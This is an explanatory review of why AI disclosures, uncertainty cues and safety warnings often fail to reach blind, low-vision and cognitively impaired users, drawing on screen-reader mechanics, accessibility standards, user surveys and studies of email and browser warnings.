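# Making AI disclosures and safety warnings work for blind and cognitively impaired users

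## AI notices, the people who use them, and where a notice can fail

Chatbots, voice assistants, apps that describe photographs and other products built on artificial intelligence (AI) carry notices. A notice is any message about the product's nature, its limits or a danger. There are five kinds of notice.

- An identity disclosure is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person. A bank's support chat might open with "I am a virtual assistant".
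- A content label is a mark telling people that someone made or altered an image, video, sound or text with AI, such as the tag "AI-generated" under a picture in a social media feed.
- An uncertainty cue is any sign that an AI answer may be wrong. An app reading out a blurred medicine label might add that the dose could be 5 or 50 milligrams.
- A refusal is an AI system's decision not to do, or not fully to do, what the user asked. Someone uploads a photo of a stranger, asks who it is, and gets the reply that the chatbot does not identify people.
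- A safety warning names a danger and says how to avoid it: "Do not use this app to decide when to cross the road. Use your cane or guide dog."

The line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window is an uncertainty cue that isn't tied to any particular answer. Like most notices, it is short on-screen text, so it works less well for the many users who have difficulty seeing the screen or reading.

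### The users and their tools

*Visual in Diverse Abilities and Barriers*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, defines blindness as a substantial, uncorrectable loss of vision in both eyes. Most people with a visual disability have low vision instead. Some see everything blurred, some cannot tell pale grey text from a white background, and others have lost the centre or the edges of their vision. A notice in small grey text at the bottom of a window poses a different problem for each of these groups.

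Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. It reads the code behind a page, so the colour and position that make a notice stand out visually do not carry over into speech. A braille display, which shows text as raised dots under the fingers, depends on a screen reader for its content, as the New Zealand Government's *Types of assistive technologies and who uses them* explains. According to guidance from the University of Arizona, these displays are usually 40 to 80 characters wide, and the user reads one line at a time. People with low vision may use a screen magnifier, which enlarges what is on the screen but leaves only a small part of the page in view. Others just increase the text size in their browser.

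Cognitive impairment means lasting difficulty with memory, attention, language or reasoning. W3C's *Cognitive and learning in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* describes intellectual disability as involving slower learning or difficulty with complex concepts. It describes dementia as including memory loss and trouble concentrating, following a conversation and finding the right word. Brain injury can happen at any age and can impair memory, speech, emotions and the ability to plan. Aphasia is a loss of language, most often after a stroke, and someone who has it may be unable to read a message but still able to reason well about what it says. Dementia affects more than 57 million people worldwide, with nearly 10 million new cases a year, according to UN News' *New guidance offers hope for reducing the global toll of dementia* (2026).

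A person's diagnosis is a poor guide to how well they can use a notice, because often only some of their functions are impaired. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, therefore recommends that designers group people by function, such as memory or attention, rather than by diagnosis.

Some people have both visual and cognitive impairments, though estimates of how many vary widely. *Carers' recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia* (Tyler, Paterson and Hutchinson, 2025) gives two figures for the share of people with dementia who are also visually impaired, 40–60% and 30–50%. *Prevalence of visual impairment in older people living with dementia* (Zhang, Roberts, Poulos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies with figures from 0.2% to 74%, some for visual impairment in general and others for single eye diseases. *Vision Impairment in Dementia Care* (Whitson, 2021) estimates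 that 3–4% of all people over 65 living in the community have limiting deficits in both vision and cognition. *The relative influence of intellectual disabilities and autism on sensory impairments* analysed Scottish census data and found that 11.4% of adults with an intellectual disability but no autism were blind or partially sighted, compared with 3.1% of adults with neither condition.

How the two impairments interact matters more than the exact share. A blind person can often work out from context what a badly coded page contains, and a person with an intellectual disability can rely on pictures and layout. *Improving the participation of adults*, a Dutch study of people with visual and severe or profound intellectual disabilities, points out that someone with both impairments cannot compensate in either way.

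### What disabled AI users report

The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, surveyed how disabled people use AI and what they think of it. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally, surveyed between 1 July and 15 October 2025. Of the respondents, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 reported none. The researchers developed the questions with more than 15 disability organisations, wrote them in plain language, and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. They defined AI broadly to include Siri, Alexa and automatic captions as well as chatbots.

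The survey sample includes 368 blind or low-vision people but only nine with an intellectual disability, and it has no separate category for dementia, brain injury or aphasia. About 72% of respondents held at least a bachelor's degree, and only 30 were over 75. The survey is therefore useful evidence about blind people who already use AI, but it provides almost no evidence about people with cognitive impairments.

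| Share of respondents | Disabled | Nondisabled |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to describe images | 44% | 26% |
| Use AI captions | 43% | 39% |
| Use AI for notes and writing | 58% | 64% |
| Rate image descriptions "mostly accurate" (users only) | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Rate captions "mostly accurate" (users only) | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Prefer a human for tech support involving an account number | 75% | 69% |

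Most people found the tools useful. Among those who used AI for notes and writing, 45% said it saved them a lot of time and 41% said a little. In the same group, 55% of blind and low-vision users called it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 56% said it made the job easier and 44% said harder, with no major difference by disability. Almost everyone (92%) had learned to use AI by trying it out alone, and 9% had learned through training at work. The notices inside a product may well be the only instruction most of these people ever get about its limits.

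Disabled users rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. That seems plausible, since a captioning error often makes no sense in its sentence, while a wrong description can still read fluently. But the survey recorded opinions and did not measure accuracy, and many of the disabled respondents who used image descriptions can see.

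The reports of harm make the favourable ratings more worrying. Roughly 19% of disabled users of image descriptions (91 people) reported a mistake that had hurt them or made their lives harder, compared with roughly 9% of nondisabled users (15 people). Heavier reliance probably explains part of the gap, because people who can read a label themselves have less need to ask an AI about it. One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The error was obvious only because the medicine was not a tablet, and a wrong number of daily applications would have gone unnoticed.

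Over half of respondents (55%) thought AI was less private than working with a human. Yet 60% of blind and low-vision users of image descriptions would prefer an AI to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. The figure fell to 16% if the tool passed the images to a technology company. These users' preference depended on how the tool handled their images, which they could learn only from a notice or from someone who had read one.

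### From source to behaviour

Researchers who study warnings on products and in workplaces have a standard account of how a message leads, or fails to lead, to action: the communication–human information processing model, or C-HIP. Its 1999 version appeared in a book edited by Wogalter, DeJoy and Laughery, in *Warnings and Risk Communication*. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide the model into two parts. In the first, a source (a manufacturer, say) sends a message through a channel, such as print or sound, to a receiver. The second part follows the message inside the receiver:

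1. Attention has to switch to the message and stay there long enough for the person to take it in.
2. The person has to comprehend the message and remember it.
3. It has to fit, or change, the person's beliefs and attitudes. Someone convinced that a product is harmless may discount a warning they understand.
4. The person needs enough motivation to accept the cost of acting on it.
5. Behaviour follows, if nothing has blocked the message earlier.

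The surroundings and the receiver's characteristics can affect every stage of the process. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) stress in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that any stage can become a bottleneck at which processing stops. Improving a later stage, for example by making the wording plainer, therefore achieves nothing if an earlier stage is still blocked and the message never reaches the person.

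Much of the evidence on the attention stage concerns sight. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) list ways to make a visual warning noticeable: large bold print, contrast, colour, borders, pictorial symbols and effects like flashing lights. They also report that voice warnings raised compliance strongly and reliably in one set of experiments, but note that sounds annoy people, especially when false alarms are common. Other findings do not depend on the sense involved. Warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space; in one study, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were working with. People also become less likely to notice a warning the more often they encounter it.

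These results come from labels, signs and alarms, so the numbers should not be applied to chat windows. The order of the steps probably still applies, with some adjustment for notices that are not warnings. An identity disclosure usually doesn't require the user to do anything in particular, so it matters mainly at the belief stage. When a system refuses a request, it has already withheld something, and the user still has to understand why and find another route.

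### "AI can make mistakes", step by step

Wogalter and colleagues say an effective warning has four parts: a signal word such as "Caution", the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. "AI can make mistakes" includes only the hazard, described in general terms. The following analysis applies the model to this notice for two imagined users, and is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

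The first user is blind and works with a screen reader. She types a question and listens to the answer. A sighted user has the notice in view whenever he looks at the input box, but a screen reader reads one piece of text at a time, so she hears the notice only if she moves to it. She has little reason to look for text she does not know is there. If the developer has left the notice out of the structure that the screen reader receives, she cannot reach it at all. In both cases, the notice fails at the channel or at attention, before its wording can matter.

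People who use other tools have similar problems. When a magnifier user enlarges the answer, the notice at the foot of the window may be outside the visible area. A braille display user can easily read the notice, which is about 20 characters long, but has to leave the answer to reach it.

A blind user who finds the line understands it immediately and may well believe it. Her next difficulty comes at motivation and behaviour, because checking an answer takes a lot of effort. If she asked what was printed on a medicine box, she cannot compare the answer with the box, and needs a second tool or another person. Blind respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind survey described asking sighted people to verify image descriptions, which takes away some of the independence they wanted from the tool.

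The second user has mild to moderate dementia and good eyesight. The line is on his screen and he may read it aloud easily, so the channel works and he at least begins to pay attention. The trouble starts with comprehension. Without any help from the line itself, he has to know what "AI" stands for, realise that it means the thing he is typing to, and conclude that a general statement about mistakes applies to the answer directly above it.

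He also has to remember the warning, despite the damage the disease has done to his memory, if he reads it at the start of a conversation and acts on an answer fifteen minutes later. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance was related to whether people remembered the warning. They advise keeping warnings brief and direct for older adults because short-term memory declines with age even without dementia. This warning is brief, but that hasn't helped him because it leaves out what he should do.

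A change that helps one user can fail to help the other, or even make things worse. If the chatbot spoke the line before every answer, the blind user would hear it, at least until she stopped noticing it, but the man with dementia would have one more thing to remember between his question and the reply. A warning symbol beside each answer might help him connect the warning to the answer, but she would get nothing from it unless the developer added alt text, a written description for people who cannot see the image. Elias, a fictional retiree in W3C's guides, has low vision, a hand tremor and mild short-term memory loss. He would have to find the line with his magnifier, then remember it after scrolling back up to the answer.

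## How a notice on a screen becomes speech or braille

The page's code, the screen reader's settings and the user's habits determine which parts of the page the user hears, and in what order.

### From page code to speech

The line "AI can make mistakes" goes through four stages before a blind user hears it.

1. The page arrives as code, mostly HTML, which marks each piece of content as a heading, a paragraph, a button and so on. Scripts add and change content while the page is open.
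2. The browser draws the page from this code. From the same code it builds the accessibility tree, the structured description that a screen reader receives in place of the page's appearance. An item in the tree has a role (such as "button"), usually a name ("Copy response") and sometimes a state ("checked").
3. The browser passes the tree to the screen reader through the operating system.
4. The screen reader turns the current item into a phrase, such as "Copy response, button", and sends it to a speech synthesiser or a braille display.

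A screen reader skips content that is missing from the accessibility tree, and the user gets no hint that anything was there. *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Gemini*, by the developer wiscer (2026), found this problem with mathematical formulas in Gemini's answers.

A screen reader speaks the contents of a page in the order they appear in the code. If a designer places a notice right beside the answer on the screen but puts its code at the end of the page, the screen reader will reach the notice last.

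Few screen reader users listen to a long page from start to finish. They can press a single key to jump between headings, or between landmarks, which mark large areas such as the menu, the main content and the footer. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), which drew 1,780 responses, 67.8% said they would first try the headings when looking for something on a long page. Only 9.7% would read through the page, and 3.4% would try landmarks. Beginners were less likely to choose headings (41.4%) and more likely to use the search function, but searching only helps someone who already knows what to search for.

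Focus is the place on the page where keystrokes take effect. The Tab key moves it from one control to the next and skips ordinary text, so someone who tabs from the input box to the Send button never lands on a disclaimer between them. Screen readers also have a reading mode in which the arrow keys move through all the text, but the user has to choose to read that way.

A live region is a part of the page whose changes the screen reader announces even when the user is reading elsewhere. If the region is marked "polite", the screen reader waits for a pause in its speech. If it is marked "assertive", the screen reader interrupts, which suits an immediate danger but can cut off the answer the user is listening to. The region generally has to be on the page before the text is added, or the screen reader may miss the change. Even a correctly coded notice may be silent, because users can turn announcements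 off, for example with the "Live Regions" checkbox in the Mac settings for VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader.

### Six designs that fail

A warning triangle is an image, and if the developer gives it no name, the screen reader announces "graphic", "button" or nothing. Lewis, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccessible and Deceptive*, interviewed a blind man who guesses what such buttons do. If a form must have a Submit button and the only candidate is "graphic 32 button", he assumes that is probably it. He can guess this way because he expects the button to be there, so the method doesn't help with a warning he does not know about.

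If colour alone marks the doubtful words in an answer, a screen reader reads them aloud just like the rest. AI models can also rely on colour in their own wording. In an example from *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), ChatGPT's instructions for sharing an Excel document included "click the green button", although the user had said they were blind and had asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions.

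A tooltip appears when a mouse pointer rests on something, and most blind users do not use a mouse. They will miss the text unless the developer also makes it available from the keyboard and in the accessibility tree. For magnifier users, the tooltip may open outside the enlarged part of the page.

Users can miss a readable disclaimer if it is in the wrong place. Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) tested four chatbots in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, and each one started the user in the input box. The answers are above that box and the disclaimer is usually below it, so a user who goes back to read an answer moves away from the disclaimer. One of Lewis and colleagues' participants complained that an unsubscribe link they wanted was far down the keyboard order of a shop's page. A disclaimer in that position would be even easier to miss, because hardly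 anyone looks for one.

When a script inserts a banner partway through a conversation, the accessibility tree changes, but the screen reader stays where the user is and announces nothing unless the banner is a live region or takes the focus. A warning that an email program adds above a suspicious message can go unannounced for the same reason.

Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it. If the answer is in a live region, each new piece can trigger an announcement, and the user may hear fragments, repeats or both. If the answer is outside a live region, the user hears nothing and has to work out when it is finished.

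*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque and Csallner, 2026) examines public bug reports and forum posts about five AI coding tools, collected up to 15 June 2026. Three language models picked out the reports about visual accessibility. All three agreed on 600, and a manual check of 50 of these confirmed 47. The largest group, 262 reports, concerned screen readers and other assistive technology. Users described streaming text that made their screen reader freeze or skip lines, and spinners that produced meaningless speech. One VoiceOver user of OpenAI's Codex could not tell when a response was finished, and periodically copied the output into a text editor to listen for differences. A screen reader could easily skip a safety warning inside such a stream.

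### One notice, before and after

Suppose an app reads a medicine label and is unsure of the dose. This version combines several of the faults above:

```html
<div class="answer">Take 1 tablet twice a day.</div>
<span class="warning-icon"
      data-tooltip="The dose may be wrong."></span>
```

The style sheet draws a yellow triangle, and a script shows the tooltip when the mouse is over the triangle. When the answer arrives, a screen reader announces nothing. If the user navigates to the answer, they hear "Take 1 tablet twice a day" and then whatever comes next on the page, without the warning.

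A corrected version could look like this:

```html
<!-- On the page from the start -->
<div role="status" class="visually-hidden"></div>

<!-- Added with the answer -->
<h3>Answer</h3>
<p><img src="warning.svg" alt="">
   Warning: the dose may be wrong.
   Ask a pharmacist to check it.</p>
<p>Take 1 tablet twice a day.</p>
```

The `role="status"` attribute creates a polite live region, and the style `visually-hidden` keeps its text off the screen but in the accessibility tree. Once the whole answer has arrived, the script writes "Answer ready, with a warning" into the region. The user hears, with small differences between screen readers:

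- "Answer ready, with a warning."
- "Answer, heading level 3", after pressing the key for the next heading.
- "Warning: the dose may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist to check it", after moving down.
- "Take 1 tablet twice a day", after moving down again.

The word "Warning" is already on the page, so the triangle image has empty alt text and the screen reader skips it. The warning comes before the dose, so users who stop listening once they have the dose have already heard it. People with low vision can see the same text, but they would miss a notice that was only in the hidden region.

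*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a similar design for a chat interface, tested and revised with a blind co-author. Hidden live regions announced changes such as "AI is thinking" and read out each answer as it arrived. User and AI messages had different heading levels, and screen-reader-only labels identified the speaker ("You said", "Assistant said").

### What the accessibility criteria leave unsolved

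The relevant technical standard is W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which many accessibility laws use as their benchmark. Version 1.0 came out in 1999 and version 2.2 in 2023, and the guidelines have three levels of strictness, A, AA and AAA (*A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, 2026). Four of the WCAG criteria matter most for notices.

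| Criterion and level | What it requires | How a notice can pass and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Non-text content (A) | A text alternative that does the same job as the image | A well-named warning icon comes 30 items after the answer |
| Info and relationships (A) | Structure that is visible in the layout also exists in the code or the text | The developer correctly marks the footer as a footer, and nobody goes there |
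| Use of colour (A) | Colour is not the only visual means of conveying something | A dotted underline accompanies the red text, and speech conveys neither |
| Status messages (AA) | A screen reader can announce results, progress and errors without a change of focus | A disclaimer that is always on the page is not a status message, so nothing has to announce it |

Other criteria cover keyboard access and the behaviour of tooltips. But "AI can make mistakes" in a plain, high-contrast footer can meet all four criteria above and still never reach a screen reader user. The criteria cover whether someone can access the content, but they don't require a caveat to be close to the answer it qualifies, and they don't limit how often a chatbot may repeat it.

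Lewis and colleagues cite evidence of this gap from cookie notices, which, like AI disclaimers, are short, standardised and easy to ignore. Clarke and colleagues evaluated the notices on 46 UK websites and surveyed 100 visually impaired people. They found that many notices met the accessibility criteria but still presented significant barriers.

Automated checkers provide even weaker evidence, because software can test only part of the standard. Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025) audited 106 chatbots in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*. The average accessibility score was about 87 out of 100 on one automated tool and 88 on another, yet more than 80% had at least one critical accessibility problem. Almost 45% of the problems were missing structure or misuse of ARIA, the attributes developers use to add roles, names and live regions to HTML.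 Checkers can also contradict each other. In a comparison included in the literature review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), Google's Bard passed one checker but had 26 ARIA issues on a second, while ChatGPT failed the first and had no ARIA issues on the second.

### Tests of AI chat tools with screen readers

For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind users between January and March 2024 and watched most of them work over a shared screen, with the screen reader audible. ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting an answer had no labels. ChatGPT and Claude lacked proper headings and landmarks, so people scrolled through the whole conversation with the arrow keys to find the latest reply. No signal marked the end of an answer. To avoid this scrolling, some users moved between messages with the shortcut for jumping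 between graphics, which worked because the screen reader announced the small picture beside each message as "graphic".

A year later, Leporini and colleagues had three blind experts and two sighted accessibility experts examine ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The blind experts each had more than 20 years' experience of screen readers and used JAWS, a screen reader for Windows. The tasks were to write a prompt, read the answer and ask for clarification, and find and copy an earlier answer.

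| Tool | While generating | When finished | Moving between messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT is generating a response" | Answer read automatically | Headings: "You said", "ChatGPT said" |
| Copilot | Nothing | Answer read automatically | Headings: "You said", "Copilot said" |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", answer not read | Headings with the text of each question |
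| Perplexity | "Pending", but not reliably | Answer not read | No headings |

In all four tools, going back to an answer took many keystrokes, and none of the Copy buttons indicated which answer it would copy. Yet all four scored above 90% on Lighthouse, Google's automated checker. Leporini and colleagues call their findings exploratory because five experts are not a sample of blind users. They also tested how answers arrive but did not check whether the disclaimers reached anyone. If a tool reads out the answer automatically but leaves the disclaimer in the footer, users will hear the answer without the disclaimer.

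The 2026 evidence on current products points to real but unstable progress, though it comes mostly from individual users, each with their own combination of screen reader and browser. In PaulMartz (2026), *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS*, a thread on a forum for blind Apple users, ChatGPT had headings and its buttons had become "Copy response" and "Copy message", which fixes complaints from 2024 and 2025. But around 17 March, VoiceOver started cutting off the last few words of each answer. Chatbots often put their caveats at the end, so the missing words could include them. By 24 March, ChatGPT had stopped reading answers aloud on that user's Mac and only announced "Response complete". He called it a "train wreck". A Windows user who always silenced the automatic reading found the same change and didn't mind.

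*Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* (Darren12, July 2026) reported that NVDA, a free Windows screen reader, now read options such as Deep Research as plain text. Pressing Enter on them often turned on the microphone instead. Several others confirmed problems with the menu, and some got around them by simulating a mouse click.

Reports on Claude conflict. wiscer (2026), in *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, tested the site with NVDA and Chrome on 3 March, found that nothing announced a finished answer, and concluded that the answers were not in a live region. Anouk Radix, a blind NVDA user, replied that live regions did exist and made the screen reader repeat partial text during streaming. She had written a script that switches them off and announces the complete answer once. Her account of the cause seems more reliable, because she had to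 find the regions to disable them. Both agree that users were not clearly told when an answer was complete. wiscer also reported no announcement of finished answers in Gemini, where Leporini and colleagues had heard one. Google may have removed it, or it may have worked with JAWS but not with NVDA. wiscer develops a free browser extension that addresses these faults, so the report's severity ratings warrant some caution.

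In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found similarly mixed experiences among 19 blind and low-vision screen reader users in the United States. Participants said accessibility had improved significantly, but they still encountered unlabelled prompt fields and unclear buttons. One heard JAWS read an answer aloud but then could not find it on the page to copy it.

These tests suggest that developers should recheck a notice after every redesign, since what ChatGPT's users heard changed twice in a single week in March.

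### When an inaccessible design misleads

A blind user who does not hear a notice may reasonably conclude that there isn't one. Lewis and colleagues studied how this happens on shopping, banking, medical and other sites. They interviewed 16 people, 15 of whom mainly used screen readers, and 11 participants also submitted 24 diary entries in total. The researchers set out to study how access barriers worsen deliberately manipulative design, but participants also kept bringing up ordinary coding faults that misled them in the same way.

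Some screen reader users had subscribed to promotions because a box was ticked in advance and had no label. On a dentist's website, the Submit and Cancel buttons were both labelled "submit". One participant pointed out that a check mark might show sighted readers that a review was paid for, but her screen reader did not read it. An "AI-generated" badge with the same fault would mislead her about a picture or an article, even if the designer did not intend it to. Lewis and colleagues argue that the effect on the user should count, not the designer's intention, and note that EU and Californian rules on deceptive design use the same standard.

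Missing labels can also give people wrong ideas about AI. Das reports in *From Practice to Perception* that many of the blind users interviewed in 2024 did not know ChatGPT had buttons for rating answers, because the buttons were unlabelled. These users assumed the system learned by storing and reusing their prompts. A sighted user with the same belief could have corrected it by noticing a thumbs-down icon.

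### Speech, sounds and vibration

The obvious remedy for a notice that nobody hears is to have the screen reader speak it every time. For a 12-word disclaimer after each of 40 answers, at 300 words a minute, the listening time is

12 × 40 ÷ 300 = 1.6 minutes,

or 96 seconds in total and 2.4 seconds per answer. At 150 words a minute it would be 3.2 minutes. A 12-word sentence also takes up about two lines on a 40-character braille display, so a braille reader would go through some 80 extra lines.

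A minute and a half spread over 40 answers is not much. The bigger problem is probably the interruption, along with the habit of silencing the speech as soon as the familiar sentence begins, which would also silence any new warning that followed it. Lewis and colleagues' participants described something similar with countdown timers on ticket sites. One had to type in his credit card number while his screen reader read out a second series of numbers, but he also felt he was missing out when it did not mention the timer at all. Others suggested announcing the time at intervals. An AI product could likewise speak the general disclaimer once, at the start, and afterwards interrupt only for a specific warning.

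Short sounds and vibrations take less time than speech but can carry much less information. The comparison below is based on what each channel can physically convey, and experiments with AI notices could well change the details.

| Channel | What it can carry | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Any message, including what to do | Takes time and competes with the answer |
| Earcon (a short sound with a fixed meaning) | One of a few fixed messages, in under a second | The user has to learn and remember it, and it cannot explain the danger |
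| Vibration | One of very few fixed messages, silently | Needs a phone or watch in contact with the body, and patterns are easy to confuse |

Earcons seem best suited to events that recur throughout the day. Dey and colleagues recommend non-visual signals for when a tool is still working, has failed or has low confidence in an answer. The first two would make good earcons because the user doesn't immediately need more detail. Low confidence is harder to convey with an earcon because the user also needs words to know which part of the answer is doubtful.

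Sound alerts don't work for everyone. In WebAIM's survey, 115 respondents (6.5%) were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing. A vibration can alert them that something has happened, but they need a braille display to read the message, and the display can show it only if the notice also exists as text in the accessibility tree. A person with memory loss may forget what an unfamiliar chime means.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a screen reader mode that combines text and sound. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the mode replaces the visual interface with labelled text in a fixed order and rings the terminal bell when the tool needs the user. It does not start automatically when a screen reader is running, so a blind programmer has to find out that it exists.

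## Danger warnings: what studies with blind users found

Email services, browsers and social media platforms warned people about dangerous content for years before chatbots became common, and researchers have studied how blind people deal with these warnings. The studies had between 8 and 41 participants each, so their percentages are rough. They are more useful for explaining why a warning failed, because in most of them participants worked through real warnings and described what they were doing.

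### Email warnings that people heard and passed over

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy sender to steal passwords, money or personal information. When Gmail or Outlook flags one, the service usually moves the email to the junk folder and adds a banner, a box near the top of the message with a sentence or two of warning.

Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024), in *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, studied these banners with 21 people, 14 blind and seven with low vision. Eighteen used a screen reader and three a magnifier, and all but two had Gmail. Participants used their own email address, device and settings during an audio-only Zoom call of about 45 minutes, whereas earlier experiments had used researchers' accounts and emails that meant nothing to the participants.

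The researchers asked each person to open a few emails in their junk folder, describe anything unusual and explain what they would do. To make a phishing banner appear, the researchers had secretly triggered a genuine account-verification email from Amazon Web Services, which they knew Gmail's filter mistook for phishing. Fourteen of the 19 Gmail users received it with the banner.

Most screen reader users and all magnifier users could access the banner's text, but many missed or ignored it, and the researchers had to direct them back to it.

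Speed was part of the problem. One participant set the screen reader much faster than ordinary speech and could not tell whether the banner was part of the email's header, which shows the sender and subject. A sighted reader sees the banner as a coloured box, but in speech the subject, the warning and the message run together in one voice. Another participant said there was no easy way to find the banner again after going past it.

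Gmail gave screen reader users an extra cue. Several people heard the word "phishing" before the sender's name, although the visible banner did not contain the word. The cue hardly helped, because they were listening for the sender and subject and did not expect anything to come first.

People who took in the whole text often had more questions than before. The phishing banner mentioned danger and stolen personal information but did not explain why this email was suspicious. One participant wondered who was trying to steal the information and whether the warning was related to other emails from Amazon. Another had once fallen for a request to change a payment card's expiry date, and doubted that a banner about "personal information" would have made them think of such a request.

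The phishing banner also had a button labelled "Looks safe", which one participant said means little to someone who cannot look. Perhaps worse, someone tabbing from button to button could easily mistake the label for Gmail's verdict on the email, when it is actually a judgement the user makes by pressing the button. Another label, "Report not spam", left one person unsure who would receive the report and whether it would unblock the sender.

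Participants said they generally trusted the filters but also relied on their own judgement. They listened for misspellings, strange punctuation and requests that made no sense for them, such as an offer of car insurance to someone who cannot drive. Six of the 21 had been victims of phishing or spam, and more than 70% had no formal training in spotting phishing.

The study probably overstates the harm from ignoring a banner. The Amazon email was genuine, so anyone who dismissed its warning was right. Participants were also looking through a junk folder, where they already had reason to be suspicious. Sharevski and Zeidieh could not test the main inbox, where a missed warning matters more. They studied the banners as they were in early 2023.

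Participants proposed the following changes, which the researchers did not test. Of the drawbacks listed, only the concern about extra sound came from participants; the others are inferences.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with "Gmail marked this email as phishing; tab to see why" | The bare word "phishing" has no source or reason | More speech before the sender's name |
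| Play a short tone before and after the warning, which users can change or turn off | Speech has no audible boundary | It adds a second stream of sound, and people may stop noticing it |
| Give the specific reason, such as the address "arnazon.com" | Users cannot check the filter's decision | The filter may have no simple reason to give |
| State a risk level | The full text takes time to hear | Users have to learn the scale |
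| Add buttons to delete the email or block the sender | Existing buttons mainly correct the filter | More controls to tab through |
| Use an unusual shape and colours that colour-blind people can distinguish | The banner blends into a page of rectangles | No benefit in speech |

### A redesigned warning, tested

One idea in the table, sounding a bell before an email warning, had already done well in an experiment. Yu, Ashok and colleagues worked with 41 visually impaired people in three stages and published the results in 2023 in *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*.

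In the first stage, 21 people sorted three emails, two of them phishing, in the researchers' Gmail account. Twelve asked to switch to Gmail's basic HTML view, a simpler page that many screen reader users preferred. That view did not show the warnings on either phishing email. Of the nine who stayed in the standard view, only two noticed any warning, and one of them went back to look only after the researchers asked whether the emails were legitimate.

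The team then developed a prototype with five of these participants. When the user opened a flagged email, a bell rang and a voice told them to press Control and 1 for details. Pressing those keys opened a warning that covered the whole page until the user closed it. The researchers kept Gmail's wording, so they were testing only how the warning was delivered.

Twenty new participants played the role of an assistant going through a manager's email. Four of the five messages they read had warnings, including one deliberately placed on a legitimate email. Everyone tried both designs, but the statistical comparison used only the design each person used first, because they already knew the emails by the second round.

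None of the nine people who began with Gmail's design noticed all four warnings, while nine of the 11 who began with the new design did. The other two heard the alert but did not press the keys, one because they were afraid of doing something wrong on the researchers' computer. The new design raised the chance of noticing a warning by about 39 percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between emails.

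The researchers could also see from keystrokes how people had missed Gmail's own warnings. One person listened to whole emails from the inbox list, which had no warnings. Others jumped straight to the message body, or moved from link to link to get past buttons such as "Reply", skipping any warning that was not a link. In the standard view, seven of eight people missed one warning icon in the header and six missed another, but nobody missed the two banners at the start of the body.

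That last result seems to conflict with Sharevski and Zeidieh's study, in which many participants passed over Gmail's banners. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Yu and colleagues told participants that some emails might have warnings and asked them to listen to those warnings. Yu and colleagues' participants also used Gmail in a desktop browser, where the banners were coded as headings and links, while 16 of Sharevski and Zeidieh's 21 participants used an email app. Yu and colleagues note that banners in Gmail's mobile app had no heading tag.

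Noticing more warnings had no significant effect on how well people recognised phishing, although with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Five of the 20 judged a phishing email to be legitimate after noticing its warning. Some trusted a familiar-looking sender or plausible content, and some found the warning's wording too tentative. The false alarm also misled some people. Three of the nine who noticed it in the new design took the legitimate email for phishing, while none of the 10 who missed it in either design did.

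### Browser warnings that fill the page

A browser can go further than an email service by replacing a suspicious site with a full-page warning that makes the user choose between leaving and continuing. Lau and Peterson (2023), in *A Research Framework and Initial Study of Browser Security*, visited eight visually impaired people and watched them deal with harmless examples of these warnings. The examples covered phishing, malware (harmful software) and faults in the security certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity. The interviews appear to date from 2015, and six of the eight people used Internet Explorer, so the details of the pages are obsolete, but the reasons people gave for their choices are probably less dated.

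Habit and confusion caused more difficulty here than inattention. In six of the 14 warning scenarios, people said they would ignore the warning if they knew the site. One woman mistook a malware warning for a certificate error, a kind of message she was used to skipping. Earlier research had found the same habit and confusion among sighted Chrome users, so neither is specific to blindness.

Wording influenced how seriously people took the danger. One man was more willing to continue when the warning read "could be unsafe" than when it read "is unsafe". Three Internet Explorer users did not know where the safe option, a link for closing the page, would take them. Another man missed the explanation behind "Learn more" because he believed that every extra click increased the risk of infection.

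Screen readers also added distractions. Two people heard the page's title, "Reported unsafe website, navigation blocked", before the warning itself. One heard the title three times in a row, and the other never listened to the rest of the page. Some users may therefore hear only a warning's title, and this one didn't include a reason or an instruction.

### Misinformation labels and reporting tools

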